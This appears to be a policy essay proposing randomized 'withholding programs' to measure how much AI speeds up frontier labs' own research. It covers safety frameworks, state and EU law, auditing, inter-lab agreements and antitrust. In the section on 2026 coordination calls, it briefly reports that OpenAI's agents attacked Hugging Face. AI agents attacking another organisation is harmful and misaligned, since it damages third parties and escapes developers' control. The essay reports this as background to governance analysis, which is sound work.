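METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Anthropic had told prospective shareholders a few days earlier that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

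Others, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, were unconvinced, according to Hyperdimensional. They objected that METR's public report lacked empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions, and that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. A withholding result would answer much of the first objection but only part of the second, because it would measure how much AI adds to researchers' work but not how much compute adds to the models.

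In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. A month later, in early December, the company did not appear to have published it. The report is important because, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans that by the time it reaches the threshold, it will have made its models harder to steal and will be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

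A safety framework should start a withholding program at a date or an event that nobody can dispute, such as the first internal use of a new model. Starting it when a lab crosses an acceleration threshold would match the point where the speedup becomes dangerous, but the lab would have to admit that it had crossed the threshold before starting the measurement that could prove it.

The threshold can also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on an "updated threshold" for automated AI research. Such updates can be improvements, and the one in version 3.1 removed an ambiguity. A withholding program would make them less troublesome, because the speedup series would stay the same and readers could compare it with both the old and new thresholds.

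### How self-imposed duties give way

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the best-documented case of a lab making a safety commitment and later weakening it. The first version, from 2023, committed Anthropic to stop developing models that crossed certain lines. Under the 2025 version, the company could deploy or store a model only if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place and a further assessment had found them sufficient.

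Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that Anthropic will no longer halt a potentially dangerous model if a competitor has already released a similar one, and that it will no longer pause if it believes it is not in the lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

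The two main reasons Anthropic gave were that AI had advanced quickly while governments had done little about its risks, and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It also said that keeping rigidly to its old approach could leave it behind its rivals. These are serious reasons for dropping a promise to pause alone, but poor reasons for dropping a withholding program, which at a share of 1% takes less than four days a year.

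Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, argues against the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version inside the company, believes that the specific commitments were a mistake and that ambitious goals work better.

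A withholding program needs a specific rule rather than a goal, because falling short does more damage here than it does elsewhere. A lab that falls short of a security goal can still end up more secure. But if a lab aims to withhold AI from 5% of its work and lets researchers choose which of the drawn tasks to do by hand, the resulting measurement may be worse than none. Anthropic has moved away from rules this specific.

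The clause also has to survive frequent revisions. The policy went through at least five between September 2023 and August 2026, or about one every seven months, so a three-year program would face about five. If each revision had a 90% chance of leaving the clause alone, the clause would have a 59% chance of surviving all five. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic can change the current text at any time, and Anthropic (2026) calls the framework voluntary.

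OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm the facts, announce the change and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. An escape clause like this would defeat a withholding program, because no rival appears to run one and a lab could therefore invoke the clause on the first day. A better clause would let a lab under pressure cut the withheld share from 5% to 1%, but no lower.

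According to Mowshowitz's account of Anthropic's own review, the old policy led to somewhat stronger safeguards before the company loosened it. It also prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks and gave lawmakers in California and New York an idea they wrote into law. A withholding clause might work the same way. Even if the first lab to adopt one dropped it after two years, legislators would have a working model to copy, with real figures for its cost.

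Within a framework like Anthropic's, the strongest place for the program is probably the regular risk report, which Anthropic intends to publish every three to six months. If each report had to give the latest speedup and the number of withheld tasks behind it, readers would notice a missing result within six months. The reporting should also be required without anyone having to request it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

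### A waiting period that could carry an experiment

Anthropic has since accepted a restriction closer to withholding than anything else a lab has announced. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

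Suppose that the new model would make all the lab's work 1.2 times as fast as the old one does. In 14 days with the old model, researchers then do what would take 11.7 days with the new one, so by the formula for lost research time, the lab loses roughly 2.3 days per model. A wait of 60 days loses 10 days, and one of 90 days loses 15. Withholding the newest model from 5% of the work for a whole quarter loses only 0.8 days. Anthropic has therefore volunteered for a larger delay than such a withholding program would impose, and has asked Congress to impose a much larger one on everybody.

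The waiting period doesn't currently measure the new model's effect, because all the capabilities researchers go without the model at the same time and then all get it. A lab could measure the effect by giving the model to a randomly chosen half of these researchers after 14 days and to the rest after 28. In the example lab, the extra delay would set the lab back about 1.2 days, and the lab could estimate a true gain of 1.2 to between roughly 1.15 and 1.25. The estimate would be somewhat less precise if each researcher's tasks resemble one another. The lab would still need to withhold all AI from a small share of work to learn the total speedup.

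The rule has the weaknesses of any self-policed promise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that outsiders can't see whether Anthropic keeps to the 14 days. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, and the company decides which work counts as safety. The same exemption would be especially damaging to a withholding program. It would remove the comparison between safety and capabilities research that safety teams have most reason to want, and give researchers a motive to describe their projects as safety work.

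Anthropic also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is more than twice the largest delay that a 5% program could cause in a year.

### What the law already requires

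California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a usable legal basis. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. They must also submit summaries of their assessments of that internal risk to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the state in writing. The law does not require them to measure how much AI speeds up their research.

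SB 53 makes a developer liable for breaking its own framework, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A lab that wrote a withholding program into the framework it publishes under SB 53 would turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. It could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. For a lab that wants others to believe its promise, this is the easiest way to attach a penalty to breaking it, and it requires no new legislation.

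Labs can avoid this obligation by keeping a separate document for legal compliance. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz takes this as proof that a company will submit one text for the law and keep another "for real". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, says the compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anyone evaluating a lab's promise of a withholding program should therefore check which document contains the promise.

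New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows SB 53's approach, including its reliance on frameworks that the companies write themselves. The New York law sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is more specific about evaluation methods. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and it lists automating AI research among the capabilities they should consider. It accepts human uplift studies, which compare people with and without AI, as one of several ways to evaluate a model, but a company can choose benchmarks or red-teaming instead. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, so a European requirement to run uplift studies would give companies a much stronger reason to comply than a Californian one.

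The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. It encourages internal controls and outside scrutiny, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the accord supports steps similar to the one Anthropic took in admitting evaluators. The accord does not set up any measurement of AI-driven research.

Amodei proposes a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier. Regulators could block a release or even internal training. An inspector can enforce a waiting period just by checking dates, without knowing how much a new model speeds up work on the next one. But whoever chooses between 60 and 90 days has to guess at that speedup, and a randomized comparison would replace the guess with a measurement.

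Such a law could also reward measurement. Suppose it set the wait at 90 days and reduced it to 60 for any lab with an audited withholding program. At a gain of 1.2 per model, the lab would save 5 days with each new model. At a speedup of 4, withholding all AI from 5% of the work would delay the lab by 3.4 days a quarter, so a lab with one new frontier model a quarter would save more time than it lost. If the program covered only 1% of the work, the same would be true even with one new model a year. Each new model would give the lab a selfish reason to continue the program.

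The January 2026 workshop report by Toner and colleagues, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, favoured giving policymakers more information about how far companies automate their own research. Disclosure would give policymakers the usage figures, surveys and spending data that labs already have. It can't reveal a speedup that nobody has measured, so a law would have to require labs to run the experiment.

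Securities law is another source of pressure. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company had already told investors in its 26 October filing that it had delayed a training run. Tech Trenches, otherwise dismissive of the delay, believes it was real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A listed lab that described a standing program to its shareholders and then quietly stopped it could face similar risk. But a lawsuit would succeed only if investors cared about the program, and most of them have little use for the results.

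### Studies that a drug regulator orders

Medicine has a long record of how companies carry out research that a regulator has ordered. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often approves a drug on condition that the maker studies it further. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) examined about 600 such studies after five to six years. Companies had finished a little over half of them and had not started about a fifth.

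This record is much better than that of purely voluntary withholding programs at frontier labs, which is roughly zero, but it is still poor for studies that the companies had a duty to do. Two of the causes would also apply to a lab. Once a drug is on sale, patients can get it from a doctor and see little reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, just as METR's developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The company also already has its approval, so it loses little by delaying. The FDA has been able to impose fines since 2007 but has seldom done so.

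Congress dealt with the second cause in 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, which rests on early evidence. This lets the regulator act while the company still wants its approval. A law on withholding programs could similarly forbid a lab to use a new model for research until the program is running and the previous quarter's results are in.

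A standing program is easier to supervise than a drug study in one respect. A drug company can say for years that recruitment is slow, and the regulator can't easily tell whether that is an excuse. A lab has to produce a set number of withheld hours every quarter, so a regulator can check after 13 weeks whether it did.

### What a workable duty would contain

The table sets out one possible duty, for companies that train frontier models and use them in their own research.

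| Part | Rule | In the 1,000-researcher lab |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum share | All AI withheld from 1% of research working time | 5,200 hours a quarter, or about 433 tasks |
| Start | The program must be running before staff use a new model for research | A missed quarter delays the next model |
| Exemptions before the draw | Up to a fifth of all work, with the projects listed in advance | Up to 200 researchers' worth of work |
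| Exemptions after the draw | Emergencies only, at most 5% of the drawn tasks | About 22 tasks a quarter |
| Reporting | To the regulator every quarter, to the public six months later | Speedup, margin of error, and tasks drawn, finished and exempted |
| Audit | An auditor makes the draw and inspects a sample of the logs | About 50 tasks a quarter |
| Penalty | Missing hours owed twice over, then a fine tied to revenue | A lab that skips a quarter owes 10,400 hours |

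The minimum is set as a share of working time rather than of tasks, so the burden does not grow as AI improves. Withholding AI for one percent of working time gives results precise enough for a regulator, and a lab that wants more detail can withhold it for a larger share.

The penalty needs the most care, because a fine that deters a lab in normal conditions may be too small in a close race. Suppose the lab values a researcher's day at $4,000 and has a speedup of 1.5. Over 65 working days, a 1% program costs it about $0.9 million a quarter and a 5% program about $4.3 million. A fine of $1 million, the maximum for one violation under SB 53, would be just enough to deter the lab from skipping the smaller program if the regulator always caught it. In a close race, a researcher's day might be worth $10,000. The smaller program would then cost $2.2 million, and the lab would rather pay the fine.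 Doubling the hours owed works better, because the lab loses research time, which is worth more to it in a closer race.

### Evasion, relocation and legal objections

A lab that wanted to stay below an acceleration threshold would want a low measured speedup, and most ways of cheating would lower it. Suppose tasks take 8 hours with AI and 12 without. If researchers secretly use AI on a tenth of the tasks where it is supposed to be withheld, those tasks average 11.6 hours and the measured speedup falls from 1.5 to 1.45. If they use it on half, the speedup falls to 1.25. Regulators should therefore usually treat the published figure as a minimum.

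Exemptions after the draw can do more harm than secret use, because managers will request them for the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose nine tenths of tasks take 12 hours by hand and the rest take 40, while all take 8 hours with AI. The true speedup is 1.85. If managers get exemptions for all the 40-hour tasks and the lab leaves these out of the withheld group, it will report 1.5. Capping late exemptions at 5% of tasks would limit the error, since half of the 40-hour tasks would stay in the withheld group and the lab would report about 1.68.

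As agents take over whole projects, fewer tasks have a human researcher who could do them by hand, so a lab could honestly meet its 1% requirement while the program covered a shrinking part of its research. This may be the hardest evasion to prevent. A law could require the lab to report what share of its research compute goes to work outside the draw. If that share passed a threshold such as half, the regulator could order the lab to switch off autonomous agents for randomly chosen projects.

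Labs would have little reason to relocate to avoid this duty. A law can apply to any company that sells its models in a state or country, wherever its researchers work, and a duty that takes less than four days a year would not justify moving a thousand people. Labs could more easily shift work to subsidiaries and contractors, so the 1% should cover research that anyone does on the lab's behalf.

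This objection is more serious when it concerns foreign rivals. If all American labs had to run the program, none of them would fall behind another, which removes the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier example, but Chinese labs would not be bound by the requirement. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months, according to Mathur. Each year, a 1% program would use up at most about 2% of a six-month lead, and a 5% program at most about 10%.

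In the United States, companies might also argue that a duty to publish results compels them to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, finding that this forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. A speedup and a count of tasks are plain facts, and courts usually let governments require companies to disclose facts. A law that also made the lab explain how dangerous its speedup was would be easier to challenge in court, so legislators should leave that judgment to the regulator.

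Congress could also override state laws. Amodei argues in his essay that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. According to Mowshowitz, a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, and that later leaked, would have displaced significant parts of state law. If Congress passed a similar bill, a lab's promise under SB 53 could lose its legal force even if the lab left its framework unchanged. To keep the promise binding under such a law, the lab would need to put it in a contract as well.

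## Agreeing with rival labs to run it together

A lab could commit to a withholding program by signing a contract with a rival lab. If both labs withhold AI from the same share of their research, neither falls as far behind the other as it would by running a program alone. Each also has a strong reason to check that the other keeps its promise.

### What the labs lose to each other

Suppose Lab A has a speedup of 1.5, Lab B has a speedup of 4, and each program withholds AI from 5% of research time. The table gives the delay per quarter under the simple formula, which ignores compute limits.

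| Who runs a program | Lab A's delay | Lab B's delay | Ground lost to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Lab A | 1.5 days | None | Lab A loses 1.5 days |
| Only Lab B | None | 3.4 days | Lab B loses 3.4 days |
| Both | 1.5 days | 3.4 days | Lab B loses 1.9 days |

If the two speedups were equal, neither lab would lose ground to the other. Here, Lab B still loses about 7.6 days a year to Lab A. The lab with the largest speedup probably also has the best models, so the leading lab has the most reason to refuse.

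The labs could reduce the imbalance by withholding less. If both withheld 1%, Lab B would lose only about 1.5 days a year to Lab A. They could also set different shares so that both lose the same amount of time, with Lab A withholding 5% and Lab B 2.2%. Each lab would then want to report a high speedup, because that would let it withhold less. An acceleration threshold gives labs a reason to report a low one, so a lab that faced both rules would gain less by distorting its result in either direction.

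The labs could instead each withhold only their newest model. If their models improve at a similar rate, both labs would lose about the same amount of time, but they would need another way to measure their total speedups.

### Whether the agreement lasts

In the earlier one-round example, each lab gets 1 if both run a program, a free-riding lab gets 1.5, and each gets 0 if neither runs one. Each lab does better by stopping, whatever its rival does. But if the labs face the same choice every quarter, a lab that stops has to expect its rival to stop too.

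Suppose each lab runs its program until it sees that the other has stopped, and then stops for good. Let δ be the weight a lab puts on the next quarter's payoff relative to this quarter's. A lab that keeps its promise gets 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). A lab that stops gets 1.5 now and nothing afterwards. Keeping the promise is at least as good if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.5, that is, if δ is at least 1/3.

A lab might also cheat in secret, for example by letting researchers use AI on the withheld tasks and reporting an invented speedup. If its rival takes four quarters to notice, the cheating lab gets 1.5 each quarter, or 1.5(1 − δ⁴)/(1 − δ) in total. Honesty is then the better choice only if δ⁴ is at least 1/3, so δ must be at least about 0.76.

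Managers care nearly as much about next quarter as about this one, so δ depends mainly on how likely they think the race is to still be open by then. If it depends on nothing else, δ is 1 minus the chance they see of someone winning this quarter.

| Quarters before the rival notices | Weight needed (δ) | Highest chance per quarter that the race ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 42% |
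| 4 | 0.76 | 24% |
| 8 | 0.87 | 13% |

A lab that sees a 24% chance of the race ending each quarter expects it to last about another year. So if cheating takes a year to detect, the agreement fails once either lab expects the race to end sooner than that. If the labs can detect cheating within a quarter, the agreement holds even when they expect the race to end much sooner.

A known end date makes the agreement harder to sustain than an uncertain one. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If both labs were certain that this would decide the race, neither would have a reason to run its program in the last quarter, because the other would have no later quarter in which to punish it for stopping. Both would foresee this, so they would have no reason to run their programs in the quarter before that either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter, back to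 the present.

The required weight of 1/3 may be too high, because it was calculated with a program costing 2 units whatever the rival does. If 1.5 of those units come from losing ground to the other lab, neither lab loses them when both run a program, so each gets 2.5 instead of 1. A free-riding lab gets 3, because it also gains when its rival falls behind. The required weight then drops to 1/6, or to 0.64 if cheating goes undetected for four quarters.

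Stopping for good is also a harsh response to what could be a mistake. If one lab has a 5% chance of wrongly accusing the other each quarter, the agreement has only a 54% chance of lasting three years. The labs could instead agree to suspend their programs for two quarters and then restart. With quick detection, this raises the required weight only from 0.33 to 0.37. But if cheating goes undetected for four quarters, a two-quarter suspension never deters it, because the cheating lab gains 0.5 in each of those four quarters and later loses 1 in each of only two. The suspension has to be longer when detection is slower.

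### What the agreement has to say

The best-known proposal for an agreement between labs, *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett), concerns pauses. It suggests that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause work on any model that fails. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates (cited in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A standing withholding program has no trigger and no end, so it needs to specify only the adjudicator, but it needs far more precise definitions than a pause does.

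Labs can calculate very different speedups from the same data. Suppose half of a lab's tasks take 12 hours each without AI and 8 with it, and the other half take 2 hours without AI and half an hour with it. The ratio of the average times is 7/4.25, or about 1.65. The average of the two speedups, 1.5 and 4, is 2.75. An agreement must specify which of these the labs will report, as well as what counts as research and what counts as AI.

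Labs that share definitions still do different work with different people. Chan and colleagues recommend that trials specify how skilled their participants are, and warn that the results depend on which tasks researchers choose. They also suggest that third parties build software to track how researchers spend their time. Two labs using the same tracker would at least count hours the same way. The labs could also give a few dozen researchers an identical set of tasks each quarter, to show how much of the difference in their results comes from the work itself.

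Verification doesn't require a lab to show its research to a rival. The labs could hire an auditor that both accept and follow the same steps each quarter:

1. The lab lists its tasks and gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the list. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the tasks, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the list.
2. A public random number that neither lab controls picks the tasks.
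3. The lab's software records when anyone uses AI on a task, but not what they ask it.
4. The auditor reads the full records of 50 withheld tasks at the lab's offices and tells the other lab only whether the program passed.

If researchers secretly used AI on a tenth of the withheld tasks, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include at least one of them. The auditor might still fail to recognize it, because people can use AI on a private phone. If the auditor recognized only one case in five, it would have a 64% chance of catching the lab each quarter. On average it would catch the lab in the second quarter, much sooner than the four quarters in the example.

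Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that evaluators with employee-like access are the key to verifying any commitment on pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Such evaluators could do the auditor's job. Access alone may not be enough, because a lab can still refuse requests for data, as Anthropic sometimes did with METR. An agreement should therefore list in advance which records the auditor can see.

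The labs could publish a pooled result to avoid revealing their own speedups. With only two labs, this fails because each can work out the other's speedup from the average. For example, if the average is 2.75 and Lab A's speedup is 1.5, Lab A knows that Lab B's is 4. With three labs, each learns only the average of the other two. A pooled result would still give forecasters a trend, but an evaluator checking a lab against its own safety threshold needs that lab's figure, which the auditor could provide in confidence. Labs may not need much secrecy here. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of such comparisons as low to moderate, partly because the results could undercut marketing claims about autonomous agents.

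Requiring every lab to withhold the same minimum number of tasks would be a heavy burden on small new labs. A margin of error of 10% takes about 430 withheld tasks a quarter, which is 1% of the work in a lab with 1,000 researchers, 5% in one with 200 and 20% in one with 50. Requiring a minimum share of tasks would be fairer but much less informative. A lab with 50 researchers that withheld 1% would finish about 22 withheld tasks a quarter and might measure a true speedup of 1.5 as anything from 1.0 to 2.3. Under the agreement, small labs could withhold 1% of their tasks and publish only their combined result.

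The agreement also has to specify what happens when a lab leaves. Suppose three labs each pay 2 for a program, and each program's results are worth 1.5 to every lab. Each lab then nets 2.5. If one leaves and the others carry on, it nets 3 instead, while the other two net 1 each, which is still better than the 0 they would get by stopping. They would probably carry on, and the departing lab would know this.

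The remaining labs can do better by sharing new results only with each other and publishing them six months later. If six-month-old results are worth a third as much as new ones, a lab that leaves gets 1 instead of 3, which is less than the 2.5 it would get by staying. No lab has to make a threat that would hurt itself. But the public also has to wait six months for the results.

If a lab had to give one quarter's notice before leaving, the other labs would have time to respond, for example by cutting their own share from 5% to 1%. The auditor should keep the departing lab's past data and publish its last result, so that the lab can't hide an unfavorable trend by leaving.

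### Labs that don't sign

Labs in the agreement still lose time to labs outside it. At a share of 1%, the loss is small compared with the lead that American labs appear to have over Chinese ones, but it could matter to an American lab two weeks ahead of a domestic rival that refuses to join.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American labs would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. That may be a good argument for a long slowdown, but a withholding program delays models too briefly for this effect to matter.

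Developers that release their models' weights for anyone to download could join like any other lab, since the program concerns how their researchers work, not how they release models. But people who download a model can use it for AI research anywhere, and no agreement between labs would measure how much the model speeds up their work.

According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei argued in his November essay that self-regulation is insufficient because one noncompliant company could endanger the public. Like the argument against pausing alone, this argument is much weaker against a withholding program, because the other labs' results remain valid even if one lab refuses to measure its speedup.

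A refusal distorts the pooled result, because the labs with the largest speedups have the most to lose by joining. If four labs have speedups of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 6, the average is 3. If the lab with a speedup of 6 stays out, the average falls to 2. A pooled result is therefore best read as a low estimate for the industry unless the leading lab is known to have taken part.

### The calls for coordination in 2026

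In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Employees of both companies soon went further.

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in late July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. It stated that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI progress. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed it. They asked for the means to coordinate later and did not call for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories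 had the political climate in mind.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, comparing an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and saying that labs must coordinate to survive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might have to pace its development to give society time to adapt.

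On 6 September, OpenAI's Pachocki expressed hope for voluntary slowdowns lasting "until shared safety bars are established". According to Kahn, Pachocki also wanted the labs' safety frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them.

Amodei published his first essay on pacing six days later. Its second step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The companies could limit training compute, the kinds of training runs, or their use of AI to improve AI, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, notes that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours.

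Others rejected the call to slow down together. Mark Zuckerberg implied that it was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The Indian Express reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump also disagreed with the call. Axios reported in September that Trump thought the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

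None of these proposals appears to include shared measurement of how much AI speeds up research. The letter's request for technical tools could cover such measurement, and Amodei's limit on using AI to improve AI would be hard to set without it. The labs currently have no common measure. Anthropic tracks its progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and OpenAI counts agent-workdays.

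By early December the calls had produced no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. The labs had signed only the voluntary White House accord. In a new memo, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Those limits would need a much more ambitious agreement than a withholding program would.

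Critics suspect the leading labs of protecting themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that the rules would stifle new companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large labs can absorb fixed costs that startups can't.

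These critics would have less to object to in a joint withholding program, since each lab would still decide what to build and when to release it. Sacks's point would apply fully only if the agreement required every company to withhold the same number of tasks. The critics would have a better case against large labs that kept new results to themselves for six months, even though the delay would stop members from leaving.

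### What competition law allows

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause could easily fall into this category because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

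Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. A lab that lost a private lawsuit could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

A joint withholding program combines two agreements that courts would probably treat differently. In the first, the labs agree to exchange measurements of how much AI speeds up their research. US courts generally judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. In the second, the labs agree to do a certain share of their research without AI. Because this slows every member a little, a plaintiff could call it a restriction on output. The labs could reply that its purpose is to measure the speedup and that it delays them by only a few days a year.

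In *AI Pacing Agreements*, Holland & Knight expects courts to view labs that jointly slow their capabilities very differently from labs that jointly invest in safety research and each set their own timelines. The labs could therefore agree on a standard of precision, such as a 10% margin of error, instead of a share of work to withhold. Each lab would then decide for itself how much to withhold to meet that standard.

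Felstead considers a pause more defensible if each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and this should hold for a withholding program too. But he warns that the features that make an agreement effective, namely commitment, verification and penalties for defection, also prove that an agreement exists. This is a problem for the repeated game, where cooperation depends on each lab knowing that the other will respond if it stops withholding. Two labs could instead each announce publicly, without consulting each other, that they will keep withholding only while the other does.

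Even public statements carry some risk. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September, basing their complaint on the companies' public statements about slowing down. The plaintiffs claim that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

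Amodei's essay suggested that governments could mediate between the labs or waive antitrust restrictions. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, and Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said it "sure sounds like moat-digging". Justice Department antitrust head Stanley Woodward believes existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any lab with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

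Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. A speedup is harder to classify than a list of software flaws. It reveals no prices or release dates, but it does reveal something about the pace of innovation, and Mondaq considers sharing that kind of information closer to a violation.

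Until 2023 the agencies also had guidance, written for health care but widely used elsewhere, on which exchanges they would not normally challenge. A third party had to run the exchange, the data had to be at least three months old, and each statistic had to combine data from at least five companies, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. The agencies have withdrawn the guidance, but a cautious lawyer would still want an exchange to meet these conditions. Two or three labs could not meet them, but a larger group that published pooled results six months late probably could.

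To reduce the uncertainty, labs can describe the program to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the program. This should be easier for a withholding program than for a slowdown, because a withholding program is much narrower. Labs can also register a joint research venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees rule-of-reason review and limits private plaintiffs to their actual damages. Holland & Knight warns that this protection is only partial, and a business-review letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs.

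The agencies have also opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Lawfare published a proposal that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 paper, notes that Anthropic has also asked regulators for guidance. Only a statute would remove most of the antitrust risk. A lab that withholds AI because the law requires it isn't conspiring with its competitors, so a legal duty would be safer for the labs than an agreement.

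European Union law takes a similar approach. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. The companies had held technical meetings about the systems and agreed not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

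The Article allows an exception for an agreement that promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it needs to and leaves real competition in place. The labs themselves would have to show that their agreement meets these conditions. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are strictest about exchanges on future prices and plans, and more relaxed about data that is old, aggregated or public, so sharing each lab's current speedup privately would be riskier than publishing it. The labs would have to weigh that risk against the main benefit of private sharing, which is that a lab loses access to new results if it leaves.

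### The Frontier Model Forum

The labs could do some of this through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work together on safety. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A very large speedup might count as a capability of concern, but the Forum does not appear to have asked its members to measure one.

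The Frontier Model Forum would be a good place to draft the common definitions, because its members already discuss how to test models. It could also submit the whole plan to the Justice Department for review. Each lab could sign its own contract with an auditor outside the Forum, since the Forum is funded by the companies it would have to check. As of 2025, the Forum's members did not include xAI or any Chinese lab.

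## Having outsiders run or pay for the program

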